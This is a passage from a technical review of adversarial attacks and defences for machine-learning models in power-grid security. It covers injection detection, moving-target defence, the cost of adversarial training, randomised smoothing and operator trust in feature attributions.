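The second test checks whether the state variables relate to each other as they normally do. Loads across a grid tend to rise and fall in related ways, so normal states are only a small part of all possible states. The test uses principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation in past data, then measures how much of a new state lies outside them. On the 14-bus grid, it kept 6 patterns for 27 state variables.

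Suppose that demand at every bus on the three-bus grid always changes in the same proportion. The angles θ₂ and θ₃ then keep their ratio of 3 to 5. An injection that shifts only θ₂, by 0.02 radians, turns (−0.03, −0.05) into (−0.01, −0.05). This breaks the ratio, so the test can flag it. An injection that shifts the angles by (−0.006, −0.010) keeps the ratio and looks like a 20 per cent rise in demand, so the test would miss it.

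The next table gives the share of slow injections that each test caught in 50 trials per cell.

| Shift per step | Over time, 14 buses | Across the state, 14 buses | Over time, 118 buses | Across the state, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05° | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.02° | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The second test depends on the total shift rather than its speed. On 14 buses, its measure passed three standard deviations at a shift of about 0.36 degrees. On a line with a reactance of 0.1 p.u., that shift causes an error of about 6 MW, compared with 70 MW for the 4-degree shift. So the test can limit the error an attacker can cause, even if it does not catch every attempt.

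The result for the 118-bus grid is weaker. A calculation that assumed ideal noise predicted that the second test would catch nearly every injection at the slowest rate, but in the full simulation it caught about half. Hoque and colleagues suspect that the accumulated shift stayed below the larger grid's detection level, which they have not measured. Combining the tests caught only 40 per cent.

False alarms could also limit their use. The target was an alarm in 5 per cent of normal runs. The 118-bus runs lasted 40 steps, so the target allows about one false alarm every 800 steps, or roughly one an hour if each step were a SCADA reading taken every four seconds. On 118 buses, the second test raised alarms in only 1.1 per cent of normal runs.

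These tests have not yet been tried against an attacker who designs injections to evade them. Hoque and colleagues calculate that, on average, 88 per cent of the energy (squared size) of a shift in a single angle falls outside the normal patterns, so an attacker who changes only one angle can hide little of the change. An attacker who coordinates changes at many buses can hide more, and the paper leaves that case to future work. The loads were also synthetic, and real seasonal variation would probably add patterns.

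*Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that rescales readings while preserving the physical relations between them, then looks for unusual patterns. The paper reports that this method detected very small injections better than several learned detectors on simulated grids of 14 to 118 buses.

### Attackers who learn from data

Some attacks in recent research, unlike the classical stealthy injection, do not require the attacker to know the grid's layout or line properties. Instead, the attacker trains a model on old measurements to produce believable false ones. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) tested three published methods of this kind on simulated grids of 14 and 118 buses in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*. Conventional bad-data detection caught at most 5 per cent of the false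 records, which is about its normal false-alarm rate.

Their experiment also shows that a detector trained on one kind of attack can perform poorly on another. They trained three types of classifier on classical injections, and all three reached an F1 score of at least 0.96 on that attack. On the generated attacks, the neural network scored 0.00 in all six combinations of grid and method. The best of the three, a set of decision trees, scored between 0.52 and 0.69. With equal numbers of normal and false records, a detector that labelled everything an attack would score 0.67.

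However, the generated readings agreed with one another too well, because a model trained to minimize its average error learns the predictable part of the measurements but not the meters' random noise. Bad-data detection flags only residuals that are too large. When Liu and colleagues also flagged residuals that were too small, they caught 89 to 99 per cent of the false records, with false alarms on about 4 per cent of normal ones. The extra check needs no retraining and takes less than a millionth of a second per record.

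The test is less reliable when meter noise departs from the usual assumptions. In one set of trials, detection fell to 70 per cent when the noise was correlated between meters. Liu and colleagues checked whether an attacker could escape detection by using a generator before its training had finished. The two-sided test still caught at least 61 per cent of the false records at every stage they compared on the 14-bus grid. They exclude attackers who adapt to the residual test in other ways. The test relies on missing noise, so its results give little indication of how well it would detect an attacker who knows this.

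Newer black-box attacks also need less contact with the detector. *HKD-ACPA* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attack that does not query the detector at all and combines damage to power lines, blocked measurements and false data on 30- and 118-bus grids. The simulation assumes that the attacker has local measurements and some of the detector's past outputs. If such attacks work outside simulations, limiting queries will not be enough, and operators will have to protect the records of a detector's decisions as carefully as the measurements.

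### What attackers have done to real grids

The documented attacks, including those on Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, look quite different from the ones studied in this research. In 2015 the intruders opened circuit breakers remotely through the operators' control systems, without needing to deceive a classifier.

Zografopoulos and colleagues add that ransomware and intrusion campaigns have repeatedly struck energy companies, and that cyberattacks in Poland in 2025 disrupted conventional, solar and wind plants. They link the Polish attacks to an outage that affected about half a million people but cite no source for it, so it should be treated as unconfirmed. None of these accounts describes an attack on a learned model.

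This is weak evidence that learned models are safe. Grid operators seem to use few learned detectors so far, so attackers have few to target, and a successful evasion might go unnoticed. The same evidence does suggest that an intruder who can reach the breakers currently has simpler options than an adversarial example. For an operator with limited money, protecting remote access probably matters more now than hardening a classifier. That would change if operators began to let the outputs of learned models trigger control actions automatically.

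### Retraining as a repeated game

One proposed answer to adaptive attackers is to keep retraining. Its supporters describe attack and defence as a game in which each side responds to the other. Ozdagli, Barreto and Koutsoukos (2020), in *@PAD*, gave an early version for a detector that separates attacks from natural disturbances. Their attacker disables up to K sensors, whose readings then arrive as zero, so that an attack looks normal. The defender solves

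min over w of max over α₁, …, αₙ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ 1 − yᵢ F( xᵢ ∘ (1 − αᵢ), w ) ]₊

Here F is the detector's answer and yᵢ the correct one, with +1 for an attack and −1 for a normal event. Each αᵢ is a list of ones for disabled sensors and zeros for working ones, ∘ multiplies the lists entry by entry, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. The structure is the same as in ordinary adversarial training, but the budget limits the number of disabled sensors instead of the size of a change.

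Ozdagli and colleagues describe three ways to do adversarial training. The defender can compute the attacks once and train a new network on them, recompute them for each batch or pass through the data, or attack the newly trained network and train again. In their introduction, they call the improvement limited, but in their list of contributions they say that the defence improved resilience considerably.

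Retraining can leave the defender always responding to the attacker's previous move. In an invented example, detector A catches 90 per cent of attack 1 and 30 per cent of attack 2, while detector B does the reverse. If the operator uses A, the attacker chooses attack 2. When the operator retrains and arrives at B, the attacker returns to attack 1. Recall is 30 per cent after each of the attacker's responses. If the operator instead picks A or B at random for each record, the expected recall is 60 per cent against either attack, as long as the attacker cannot see the choice in time. This example shows why a game-theoretic defence often involves randomness as well as new training data.

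The measured results for grids cover only a few rounds of adversarial training. Hoque and colleagues recovered part of the lost recall with one round of training on feasible attacks, and Tian and colleagues forced the attacker to make larger changes with three rounds. Neither experiment tested what happens when both sides keep adapting, so it is unclear whether the defence would keep improving, level off or cycle.

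*Redefining Adversarial Dynamics* proposes a broader version with game-theoretic models, human oversight and a simulated copy of the grid for testing. It also acknowledges that operators rarely use continual learning because of concerns about stability, compatibility and the lack of safety guarantees. Those concerns seem justified, because a detector that keeps learning from live data could learn to treat a slow injection as normal, just as the forecast does in the test over time. Each update also takes more training time and has to be checked before use.

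### Moving-target defence

Moving-target defence changes the system so that the attacker's knowledge becomes out of date. Zografopoulos and colleagues distinguish changes to the physical grid, to the communication network and to the learned detector. The physical version can use devices that alter a power line's reactance. H depends on the reactances, so a stealthy injection computed from the old values may no longer be consistent with the changed grid.

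On the three-bus grid, the angle differences around the triangle have to add up, which requires

x₁₂ P12 + x₂₃ P23 = x₁₃ P13

where x₁₂, x₂₃ and x₁₃ are the reactances. At first all three are 0.1 p.u. The operator now raises x₂₃ and updates the state estimator, while the attacker still uses the old H. The table gives the residual that two formerly stealthy injections leave, without meter noise.

| Increase in x₂₃ | Residual from (−0.2, 0, +0.2) | Residual from (−0.5, 0, +0.5) |
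|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| 10% | 0.011 | 0.028 |
| 20% | 0.022 | 0.054 |
| 30% | 0.031 | 0.078 |

If bad-data detection flags residuals above 0.03, a 20 per cent change exposes the larger injection, but exposing the smaller one requires a change of about 30 per cent. Raising all three reactances by the same percentage would expose neither, because the equation would stay the same.

Some injections remain stealthy after any such change. An attacker who lowers P12 and P13 by 0.2 and leaves P23 alone satisfies the equation whatever the value of x₂₃. Larger grids can have the same limitation. The standard 14-bus grid has 13 unknown angles and 20 lines and transformers. In the DC model, the stealthy injections form a 13-dimensional set within the 20-dimensional space of flows, both before and after a change, so the two sets share at least 13 + 13 − 20 = 6 dimensions. An attacker unaware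 of the change is unlikely to choose an injection from this overlap, so the defence works best against someone with outdated knowledge.

Each change can also cost the operator money. With the same generation and demand, a 20 per cent increase in x₂₃ moves 1.25 MW from the route through bus 2 to the direct line between buses 1 and 3. On a heavily loaded grid, such shifts can force the operator to use more expensive generators. The shifts also appear in the meter readings, from which a patient attacker could learn the new reactances, so the operator has to change them again before that happens.

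Changing the learned detector avoids these physical costs. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a framework that takes a majority vote among varied detectors and also alters line reactances. They say the combination performs strongly with fewer models, less adversarial training and only small changes in reactance, but their description includes no detection rates or costs.

How much it helps to use several detectors depends on whether an attack computed on one also fools the others. In Tian and colleagues' tests, perturbations tailored to one signal rarely misled a second model, which supports using several. Universal perturbations usually misled the second model too, so switching detectors would have stopped few of them.

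## How much time does adversarial training add, and when does it matter?

Training time matters to defenders who need new models often because they retrain against new attacks or keep changing line reactances. People who complain that adversarial training is slow tend to lump together four sources of delay. The first is initial training, which happens once, before anyone uses the model. The second is retraining, which happens whenever the grid or the attacks have changed enough to make the model unreliable. The third is simulating the grid's physics at each step of the attack search, which lengthens both initial training and retraining when it is required. The fourth is prediction, the only one that occurs while an operator or a relay is waiting for an answer.

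### Counting the passes

To train a neural network on one batch, the program runs a forward pass, which computes the outputs and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes how the loss depends on the weights. Call the time for the pair c. A PGD step also needs a forward and a backward pass, this time to find out how the loss depends on the readings. K steps therefore take about Kc, and the weight update takes another c:

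T(adversarial) / T(ordinary) ≈ (Kc + c) / c = K + 1

Training against a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as long as standard training, and training against the one-step FGSM takes about twice as long. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a study of image classifiers, also reports that multi-step training adds an order of magnitude more computation.

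The formula slightly overstates the training time. In a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, the forward pass takes one matrix multiplication. The backward pass takes two, one for the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs and one for the gradient with respect to its weights. An attack step doesn't need the weight gradient, so it takes two multiplications instead of the three in an ordinary update. If the software skips that gradient during attack steps, the ratio is (2K + 3)/3, or about 7.7 for ten steps. Keeping the clean inputs in every batch, however, adds another c, and restarting a ten-step search from five random points raises the factor from 11 to 51.

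Much of the grid research uses lighter versions of adversarial training that add far less time. Song and colleagues added 1,000 fixed examples to their training set. If each took ten steps to generate, the attack required 10,000 gradient computations, equivalent to less than two and a half passes through the original data. The larger training set lengthened each pass by less than a quarter. Madabhushi and Dewri altered only 5 per cent of their training examples, using a single step, which would add about 5 per cent to training time.

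Published comparisons of ordinary and adversarial training time for the same grid model are hard to find, so the factor of eleven is a calculation rather than a measurement on grid data.

### More epochs, and robustness that fades

The factor K + 1 compares training runs with the same number of epochs, or passes through the data. Adversarial training often needs more epochs, because the attack examples change after every update and the model has to give the right answer throughout a region around each record instead of at a single point. Covering a region usually requires a more complicated decision boundary. It can also require more data, because a model may learn to resist attacks around the records it has seen but not around new ones. With K = 10, if a model needed twice as many epochs on twice as much data, one hour of ordinary training would become 44 hours.

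Training can also take longer even when it needs fewer epochs or rounds. Alsaidlani and colleagues describe a defence for industrial networks in which several sites train a shared model with the help of synthetic data. The model converged 34 per cent faster and needed 42 per cent fewer rounds of communication, but training took 29 per cent longer, presumably because each round involved more work.

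In image classification, robustness on new data often peaks partway through multi-step adversarial training and then declines, even though the model keeps improving on attacked versions of its training data. This is called robust overfitting. Clean accuracy may keep rising during the decline, so it is not a reliable way to detect it. The usual remedy is to attack a separate validation set after every epoch and keep the weights from the epoch with the highest robustness. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) follows this practice and reports each model's scores at its peak robustness.

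This check also takes time. If the validation set is a fifth of the size of the training set, a ten-step attack on it takes the equivalent of two passes through the training data, which adds about 18 per cent to an epoch of ten-step training. An epoch of one-step training takes only two passes, so the same check doubles its length. A smaller validation sample would be faster to check but give a noisier result.

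It is unclear whether grid models lose robustness in this way, because a single score at the end of training can't show whether robustness peaked earlier. A grid study looking for that peak would need validation records from a later period than its training records, because shuffling could hide the decline.

### From one hour to many grid layouts

When an operator opens a line, the grid's layout changes, and so does the set of stealthy injections. A model trained for the old layout may then need replacing. One response is to train a model for every layout in advance. The table below assumes a grid with 100 lines and a single processor that takes one hour to train each model ordinarily, or eleven hours with ten-step adversarial training.

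| Layouts covered | Models | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current one | 1 | 1 hour | 11 hours |
| Planned maintenance | 20 | 20 hours | 9 days |
| All lines in service, and each single outage | 101 | 4 days | 46 days |
| The same, and each pair of outages | 5,051 | 210 days | 6.3 years |

The models are independent, so 101 processors could train all the single-outage models in eleven hours. That is still too long for a model that has to be ready overnight, and more processors would help only if each training run were split across several of them. The speedup from splitting a run is usually less than proportional to the number of processors.

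An unexpected outage is harder to prepare for. In this example, an ordinary model for the new layout is ready after one hour and a hardened one after eleven, and someone has to approve either one before use. Until the hardened model is ready, the operator could fall back on conventional simulation or use the ordinary model. Using the ordinary model leaves the operator without a hardened one for ten hours, which an attacker might exploit, particularly one who caused the outage.

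Training a separate model for each grid layout takes the most time. A designer can instead train one model on many layouts, with the circuit breaker positions among its inputs, but this makes the task harder to learn. The designer could also fine-tune the existing hardened model for each new layout. If fine-tuning took a tenth of the epochs, training would take 1.1 hours instead of 11. How well fine-tuning works on grids probably depends on how much an outage changes the power flows.

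### A detector that trains in under a second

The random forest of Hoque and colleagues is a counterexample to the claim that hardened detectors are slow to train. It has 300 decision trees and was trained on at most about 1,500 windows. Training takes 0.8 seconds, and classifying a window takes 0.30 milliseconds. The paper does not specify the hardware or whether the 0.8 seconds refers to the plain or the adversarially trained forest, but the difference between the two forests is unlikely to matter much. Training on ten times as many windows would probably take around ten seconds.

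A forest has no gradient, so the factor K + 1 doesn't apply, and the added time comes from searching for evasions. In the experiment on the 14-bus grid, the search ran for eight generations. With, say, 20 candidates per generation and 0.30 milliseconds per candidate, attacking all 840 training records that contain injections would take about 40 seconds. That is far longer than the training would take, but the whole procedure would still finish in about a minute.

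Training this quickly would help with drift. The recordings behind the forest's results span only minutes for each class, yet its score was already lower on later windows. If data on a working grid changed as quickly, a network that needed eleven hours of training would be out of date before it was finished, while an operator could retrain the forest many times a day. Frequent retraining might not restore the score, though, because it needs new, correctly labelled records, and labelled attacks are scarce.

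The forest's short training time suggests that training time is mainly a problem for large neural networks. However, the forest recovered only part of what it lost under attack, so training quickly does not make it a good defence.

### Cheaper training and its sudden collapse

For neural networks, one-step training reduces the slowdown from a factor of eleven to about two, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks. In one training run in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, accuracy on validation images under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45 to 0.5 per cent within one epoch. The model still resisted FGSM, a one-step attack, so training appeared normal. In a rerun that saved the weights every 100 batches, clean accuracy rose during the collapse.

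Suppose an attack can change a single reading by up to 0.10 p.u. FGSM only moves the reading by the full 0.10, up or down. A model trained against FGSM can therefore satisfy its training objective by classifying the record correctly at 0, +0.10 and −0.10, even if it is wrong for every change between +0.03 and +0.07. A PGD attack with steps of 0.04 could fall in that range on its first step.

This also suggests that a falling loss can be an early warning sign when FGSM moves a reading in the direction that should raise the loss. The model's response must then be strongly curved between the original and altered readings. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls such cases abnormal adversarial examples and finds a few of them before the collapse begins. It adds a penalty to discourage them, which prevented the collapse in its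 experiments and added a negligible amount of computation.

*SORA* (2026) groups the many other remedies into random noise, penalties on the loss, and adaptive step sizes. The simplest is to start FGSM from a random point within the budget. A later version, N-FGSM, uses stronger noise and doesn't cut the result back to the budget. In the example above, random starts would place some training points inside the gap, so a weakness there would be less likely to remain after training.

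Other methods save time by reusing gradients. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes Free-AT, which gets the gradients for the attack and the weight update from the same backward pass. Free-AT repeats each batch several times and updates both the perturbation and the weights on every repeat. With eight repeats per batch and an eighth of the epochs, it takes about as long as standard training. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) lists a related method that starts each attack from gradient information collected earlier in training, so a single step produces a stronger attack.

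The problem remains open in 2026. *FastAT Benchmark* still treats the collapse as a central obstacle to fast training. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) found that a standard penalty on the size of the weights did not prevent it. Capping the weights partly helped, but the collapse could return at any point in training.

One-step adversarial training looks more promising for fine-tuning than for training from scratch. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, an image model trained from scratch with FGSM, a one-step attack, had almost no robustness to PGD by the end of training at a budget of 8 (probably on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255). Starting from a pre-trained model, one-step training stayed stable at budgets below 24 when only the bias terms were adjusted, and below 16 with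 small added layers called adapters. A grid operator who fine-tunes a hardened model after an outage might therefore be able to use the faster attack, but all of this evidence comes from images. Power readings have different scales and are strongly linked to one another, and either difference could change the budget at which training collapses.

Song and colleagues' FGSM-trained network failed against PGD in a way that looks similar, but they trained it on a fixed set of examples, so it may never have learned to resist PGD. A designer using one-step training on a grid should run a multi-step attack after every epoch and save the best weights. A collapse in training would then waste some computing time but wouldn't put an unprotected model into service.

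### When each attack step needs a simulation

Falsified readings do not change the grid, so most attacks on a model's inputs need no new simulation. In the DC model, computing a physically feasible injection Hc takes one matrix multiplication, which adds little to a training step. The full alternating-current equations take more computation, especially if every falsified state must also respect generator and line limits. The computation needed rises sharply when the attacker acts on the equipment, for instance by switching loads or disconnecting lines, because training must then simulate the grid's response.

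Training a stability model for 50 epochs on 10,000 records, with ten attack steps per record, requires five million simulations if each step needs one. At 10 milliseconds each, they would take 14 hours. Song and colleagues show example trajectories that last five seconds and note that simulations often take much longer than the events they model. Even if they ran in real time, five million five-second simulations would take 289 days on one processor, compared with 14 hours to simulate each record once. In that case, using one attack step instead of ten would save far more time than speeding up the neural network. A designer would probably have to replace the simulator with a faster approximation or compute a limited set of attacks in advance.

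### Control agents

Reinforcement-learning agents learn by acting in a simulator, so training them takes simulation time even without an attacker. The complaint about slow convergence therefore applies more to them than to classifiers.

An early example shows that an adversary can add almost no training time. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes the opponent used in the Learning to Run a Power Network competition. The agents controlled a simulated grid based on a third of the standard 118-bus system. Once a day, at a random time, the opponent disconnected one of ten lines for four hours. It chose heavily loaded lines more often, but scaled the probabilities by each line's average load to spread the attacks fairly evenly.

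This opponent follows a fixed rule, so it needs no gradients or training. The organisers considered training an opponent but did not, because it would have needed reliable and varied agents to train against.

Omnes and colleagues then ran several agents with and without the opponent. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than doing nothing, and 80 means it completed every scenario. The first three agents in the table came from the competition with the opponent, and the fourth came from a competition without it.

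| Agent | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| binbinchen | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| lujixiang | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| zenghsh3 | 58.2 | 19.1 |

The agents that had faced the opponent held up better, but Omnes and colleagues acknowledge that one agent is a weak basis for comparison. The teams also used different designs. When the researchers simulated losing each of the ten lines at every time step, rl_agnet was clearly the best prepared, while binbinchen was not substantially better prepared than a simple baseline.

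Training against an adversary takes much longer when the adversary learns too. In the master's thesis *The ART of CityLearn*, Broda-Milian (2024) trained agents that decide each hour how much to charge or discharge a building's battery. In the method he tested, the agent first learns to cope with an adversary that alters its readings, then the adversary learns to exploit the updated agent, and the two keep alternating. Ordinary training levelled off after about 50 simulated years. The initial plan added ten alternations of 20 years each, for a total of 250 years, five times as many. One type of agent then needed 100 years per alternation before its learning curve began to flatten. Ten alternations of that length would bring the total to 1,050 years, 21 times the ordinary amount.

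Setting the adversary's strength also took trial and error. When the adversary could change the direct-sunlight reading by up to 75 per cent of its range, with similarly generous limits on most other readings, the agent learned never to charge or discharge the battery. No attack could make that policy worse, but an agent that never uses the battery is useless. Halving the limits left the adversary too weak to affect the agent. Limits slightly above half the original values worked better, and the best agent began by training against random changes. Each setting took a separate training run, so finding suitable limits can take longer than the final training. Longer training would not help in the cases described in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, where the attack leaves the agent without any acceptable action.

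Agents may gain some robustness without adversarial training. Under a PGD attack, Broda-Milian's agent that could choose any charging level switched between charging and discharging in 27.4 per cent of its decisions, compared with 4.2 per cent for an agent that chose from a fixed list of levels. A stronger attack raised these figures to 95.7 and 26.1 per cent. The two agents also used different learning algorithms, so the fixed list may not explain the whole difference.

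### Deadlines on a running grid

Adversarial training adds no delay when a relay needs a prediction. The training is done beforehand, and it changes a network's weights but not its size, so a hardened network predicts as fast as an ordinary one with the same structure. Song and colleagues ran their hardened network on one graphics processor and found it comparable in speed to their ensemble of small networks, which took less than a millisecond.

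The next table compares that speed with the time available for various tasks. The last column gives the number of one-millisecond evaluations that fit into this time if they run one after another. Some of the times are intervals between measurements or decisions rather than formal deadlines, but a model that takes longer than the interval will fall behind.

| Task | Time available | Source of the figure | Evaluations at 1 ms each |
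|---|---|---|---|
| Following phasor measurements | 0.033 s | Li and colleagues | 33 |
| Disconnecting a short circuit | 0.1 s | Song and colleagues | 100 |
| Intrusion detection, fast data | 0.5 s | Hoque and colleagues | 500 |
| State estimation from SCADA readings | 2 to 4 s | Li and colleagues | 2,000 to 4,000 |
| Short-term voltage stability | several seconds | Song and colleagues | a few thousand |
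| Intrusion detection, slow control traffic | 120 s | Hoque and colleagues | 120,000 |
| Checking the effect of possible outages | 15 minutes | Omnes and colleagues | 900,000 |
| Battery control in a building | 1 hour | Broda-Milian | 3.6 million |

Frequency control and dispatch fall within the same range. Control centres typically send correction signals to generators every few seconds, and many recalculate the dispatch every five minutes.

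A single prediction is fast enough for every use in the table, though the margin is smaller for protection. The 0.1 seconds is the time between a fault and its removal in one of Song and colleagues' simulations, and the circuit breaker needs part of that time to open. Song and colleagues also measured their times on a research server. A small computer in a substation would be slower, and readings take time to reach a model in the control centre.

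For intrusion detection, most of the delay comes from collecting the data. The forest takes 0.30 milliseconds, less than a thousandth of its half-second window. With two-minute windows, an attack that starts at the beginning of a window could go unnoticed for two minutes, however fast the model is. Some detectors are slow for reasons unrelated to adversarial training. Alsaidlani and colleagues describe one for industrial networks that takes 20 to 21 seconds per prediction, and they consider it better suited to offline analysis.

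Omnes and colleagues report that operators are moving from checking for possible outages every three hours to every 15 minutes, which leaves a twelfth of the time to simulate what would happen if each line failed. They propose training an agent in advance to handle such failures. Even a long training run would then save time during operation, because the agent wouldn't need to simulate every failure.

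### The price of many votes

Randomised smoothing is the main exception to fast prediction, because it runs the model on many noisy copies of each input. Voráček calls the time it needs for prediction and certification its main weakness. At 0.30 milliseconds per copy, Hoque and colleagues' forest would take 30 seconds to process the usual 100,000 copies for each half-second window. At one millisecond each, that many evaluations would take 100 seconds, which would fit only the windows of two minutes or longer in the table.

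Running the copies in parallel saves time, but larger models still need a lot of computation. Song and colleagues' network takes about 1.4 billion arithmetic operations per assessment, so 100,000 copies need 140 trillion. A graphics processor that sustains 10 trillion operations a second would take 14 seconds, which is too long when instability develops within several seconds.

An operator can accept a smaller guarantee in return for speed. About 1,670 evaluations of the forest fit into half a second. Real evaluations are rarely unanimous, but if all 1,670 gave the same answer, they would certify a radius of about 2.6σ. That is more than two-thirds of the 3.8σ that 100,000 unanimous evaluations would certify, with about a sixtieth of the work.

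Voráček's solution is to let the number of copies depend on the record. His method updates its estimate as the votes come in and stops when it can decide whether the record is certifiable at the required radius. Ten votes may be enough to show that it is not. Stopping early with an ordinary confidence interval would invalidate the guarantee, so he uses a sequence of intervals that are all valid simultaneously. Stopping early greatly reduces the average number of votes, but a record close to the limit can still need very many. For a task with a hard deadline, the operator would have to cap the number of votes and decide in advance what to do if the cap is reached without an answer.

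## Can operators understand an adversarially trained model?

When an intrusion detector raises an alarm, a control-room operator has to work out whether the alarm is real, whether an attacker or a broken device caused it, which readings are still reliable, and whether to act now or keep watching. Acting could mean switching to backup measurements, cutting a remote link or sending a crew to a substation, all of which waste time and money if the alarm is false.

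People respond differently to attacks on industrial control systems (ICS) than to faults in them, according to 19 interviews with researchers, security experts and plant engineers in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020). A technician can replace a failed sensor, for instance, but after an attack the other readings from the same substation are suspect too.

Line protection and short-term voltage stability leave no time for a person to decide. An operator has more time to respond to an alarm about slow control traffic or one from a model that predicts trouble. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes a competition in which learned agents had to warn operators of problems on a simulated grid. The organisers took operators' mental workload into account, but the alarms still relied mostly on fixed rules.

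A useful explanation would name the suspect reading, give the value the model expected, suggest a likely cause and propose a check the operator can carry out. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) comes close. It uses a large language model to turn learned rules about sensors and actuators into plausible causes and verification steps, and supports these explanations with a qualitative analysis.

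### What operators have said about trust

Much of the literature claims that operators distrust black-box models but gives no evidence from operators. *Redefining Adversarial Dynamics* cites other papers for this claim and has no operator data. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of industrial systems, concludes that operators are unwilling to trust black-box alerts, also without data. According to *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025), an operator with an unexplained alert must either ignore it or order a costly emergency shutdown, but this omits ordinary options such as phoning the substation or checking a neighbouring meter.

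Evidence from interviews is more mixed. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025), in *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, interviewed 18 practitioners and found that they often struggled to diagnose alarms, which supports the case for explanations. But the practitioners also had little trust in vendors' technology, a broader complaint than opacity. The researchers suggest pilot projects that let staff try a model and see how it behaves.

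In the interviews for *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024), five participants complained about false positives from a commercial AI monitoring product, and three of them ignored its alert e-mails as a result. Neither set of interviews was specific to grid control rooms, but they suggest that false alarms damage trust at least as much as missing explanations do.

Operators can trust a system more without clearly performing better. In an experiment in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), operators who could choose which information to see rated their trust at 4.04, compared with 3.66 for those who could not, and worked faster. They scored 55.0 per cent on performance, against 50.6 per cent, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

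*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of drone operators, uses a more suitable measure. It records each operator's decision before and after seeing the model's explanation. One score measures how often operators correct their own mistakes when the model is right, and the other measures how often they keep a correct judgment when the model is wrong. An explanation that raises trust but lowers the second score is making operators too willing to accept bad advice.

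### Feature attribution through Shapley values

The most common explanations are feature attributions, and many of them use Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the input features and the payoff is the model's output:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · ( f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) )

F is the set of all features, S is a subset without feature i, and f(S) is the model's output given only the features in S. The formula measures how much adding feature i changes the output, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. In practice, a program fills in the missing features with values from reference data.

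Suppose a detector uses two features, the number of packets in a window and the variation in current. It estimates the chance of an attack as 0.10 with neither feature, 0.50 with the packet count alone, 0.20 with the current variation alone and 0.90 with both. The packet count raises the estimate by 0.40 if it is added first and by 0.70 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The current variation raises the estimate by 0.10 or 0.40, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.80, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

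Hoque and colleagues applied SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, to their random forest. Calculating these values directly would involve about 17 billion possible subsets of the 34 features, but faster algorithms exist for decision trees. Both physical and network features mattered, and the two most influential were the packet count and the total packet length in each window.

Since each class came from its own recording session, either feature could identify the session instead of the attack. The attribution gave the researchers a specific reason to suspect their data, which accuracy alone would not have done, but it doesn't prove that the forest relied on this shortcut.

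Direct inspection of the data revealed another weakness. In one test, the forest identified every window with falsified readings because they pushed the variation in current about 11 standard deviations from normal. Such findings help an analyst who has weeks to examine a model, but an operator responding to an alarm needs to know why the model flagged one particular window, and attribution is less reliable for single windows.

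### Blame on the wrong meter

In the three-bus grid, suppose a detector scores readings by the mismatch between P12 + P23 and P13, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds 0.05 p.u. On a typical day the flows (P12, P13, P23) are (0.2, 0.4, 0.2). Today the true flows are (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), but an attacker keeps the P12 reading at its usual 0.2. The detector receives (0.2, 0.5, 0.2), computes a mismatch of 0.1 and raises the alarm. The Shapley values for this score depend on the readings chosen as a reference.

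| Reference readings | P12 (falsified) | P13 (correct) | P23 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical day: (0.2, 0.4, 0.2) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Accurate forecast for today: (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

With the typical day as the reference, the calculation attributes the entire rise in the score to P13, because it is the only reading that differs from usual, even though its meter is correct. That explains why the score is higher than on a typical day, but the operator wants to know which meter is wrong. Using an accurate forecast as the reference gives the right answer here. Without one, the operator cannot identify the false reading from the single balance equation, whatever explanation method they use.

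Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested this kind of diagnosis on a larger scale. They compared eight attribution methods, including SHAP, on 156 manipulations of sensors and actuators in water systems and a simulated chemical plant. An earlier study, whose data set contained 32 attacks, had located eight out of ten by looking for the readings with the largest prediction errors. That approach performed poorly on the broader set.

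The other methods did better only when they analysed data from the start of the anomaly. Detectors often raised the alarm either immediately or much later, and attributions at those points were inaccurate, possibly because an early window contains little evidence and the disturbance has spread to other equipment by the time of a late alarm.

Combining several methods worked better than using any one alone. Small manipulations of actuators that have only a few fixed positions were the hardest to attribute, which is a concern for grids because circuit breakers are either open or closed. The researchers think attribution could be useful for work that doesn't have to happen in real time.

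*Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) describes SHAP and similar methods as impractical for large water systems because they focus on individual features and miss the interactions between sensors and actuators. The same objection probably applies to grids, since power flows are also tightly linked.

### Does adversarial training make a model harder to understand?

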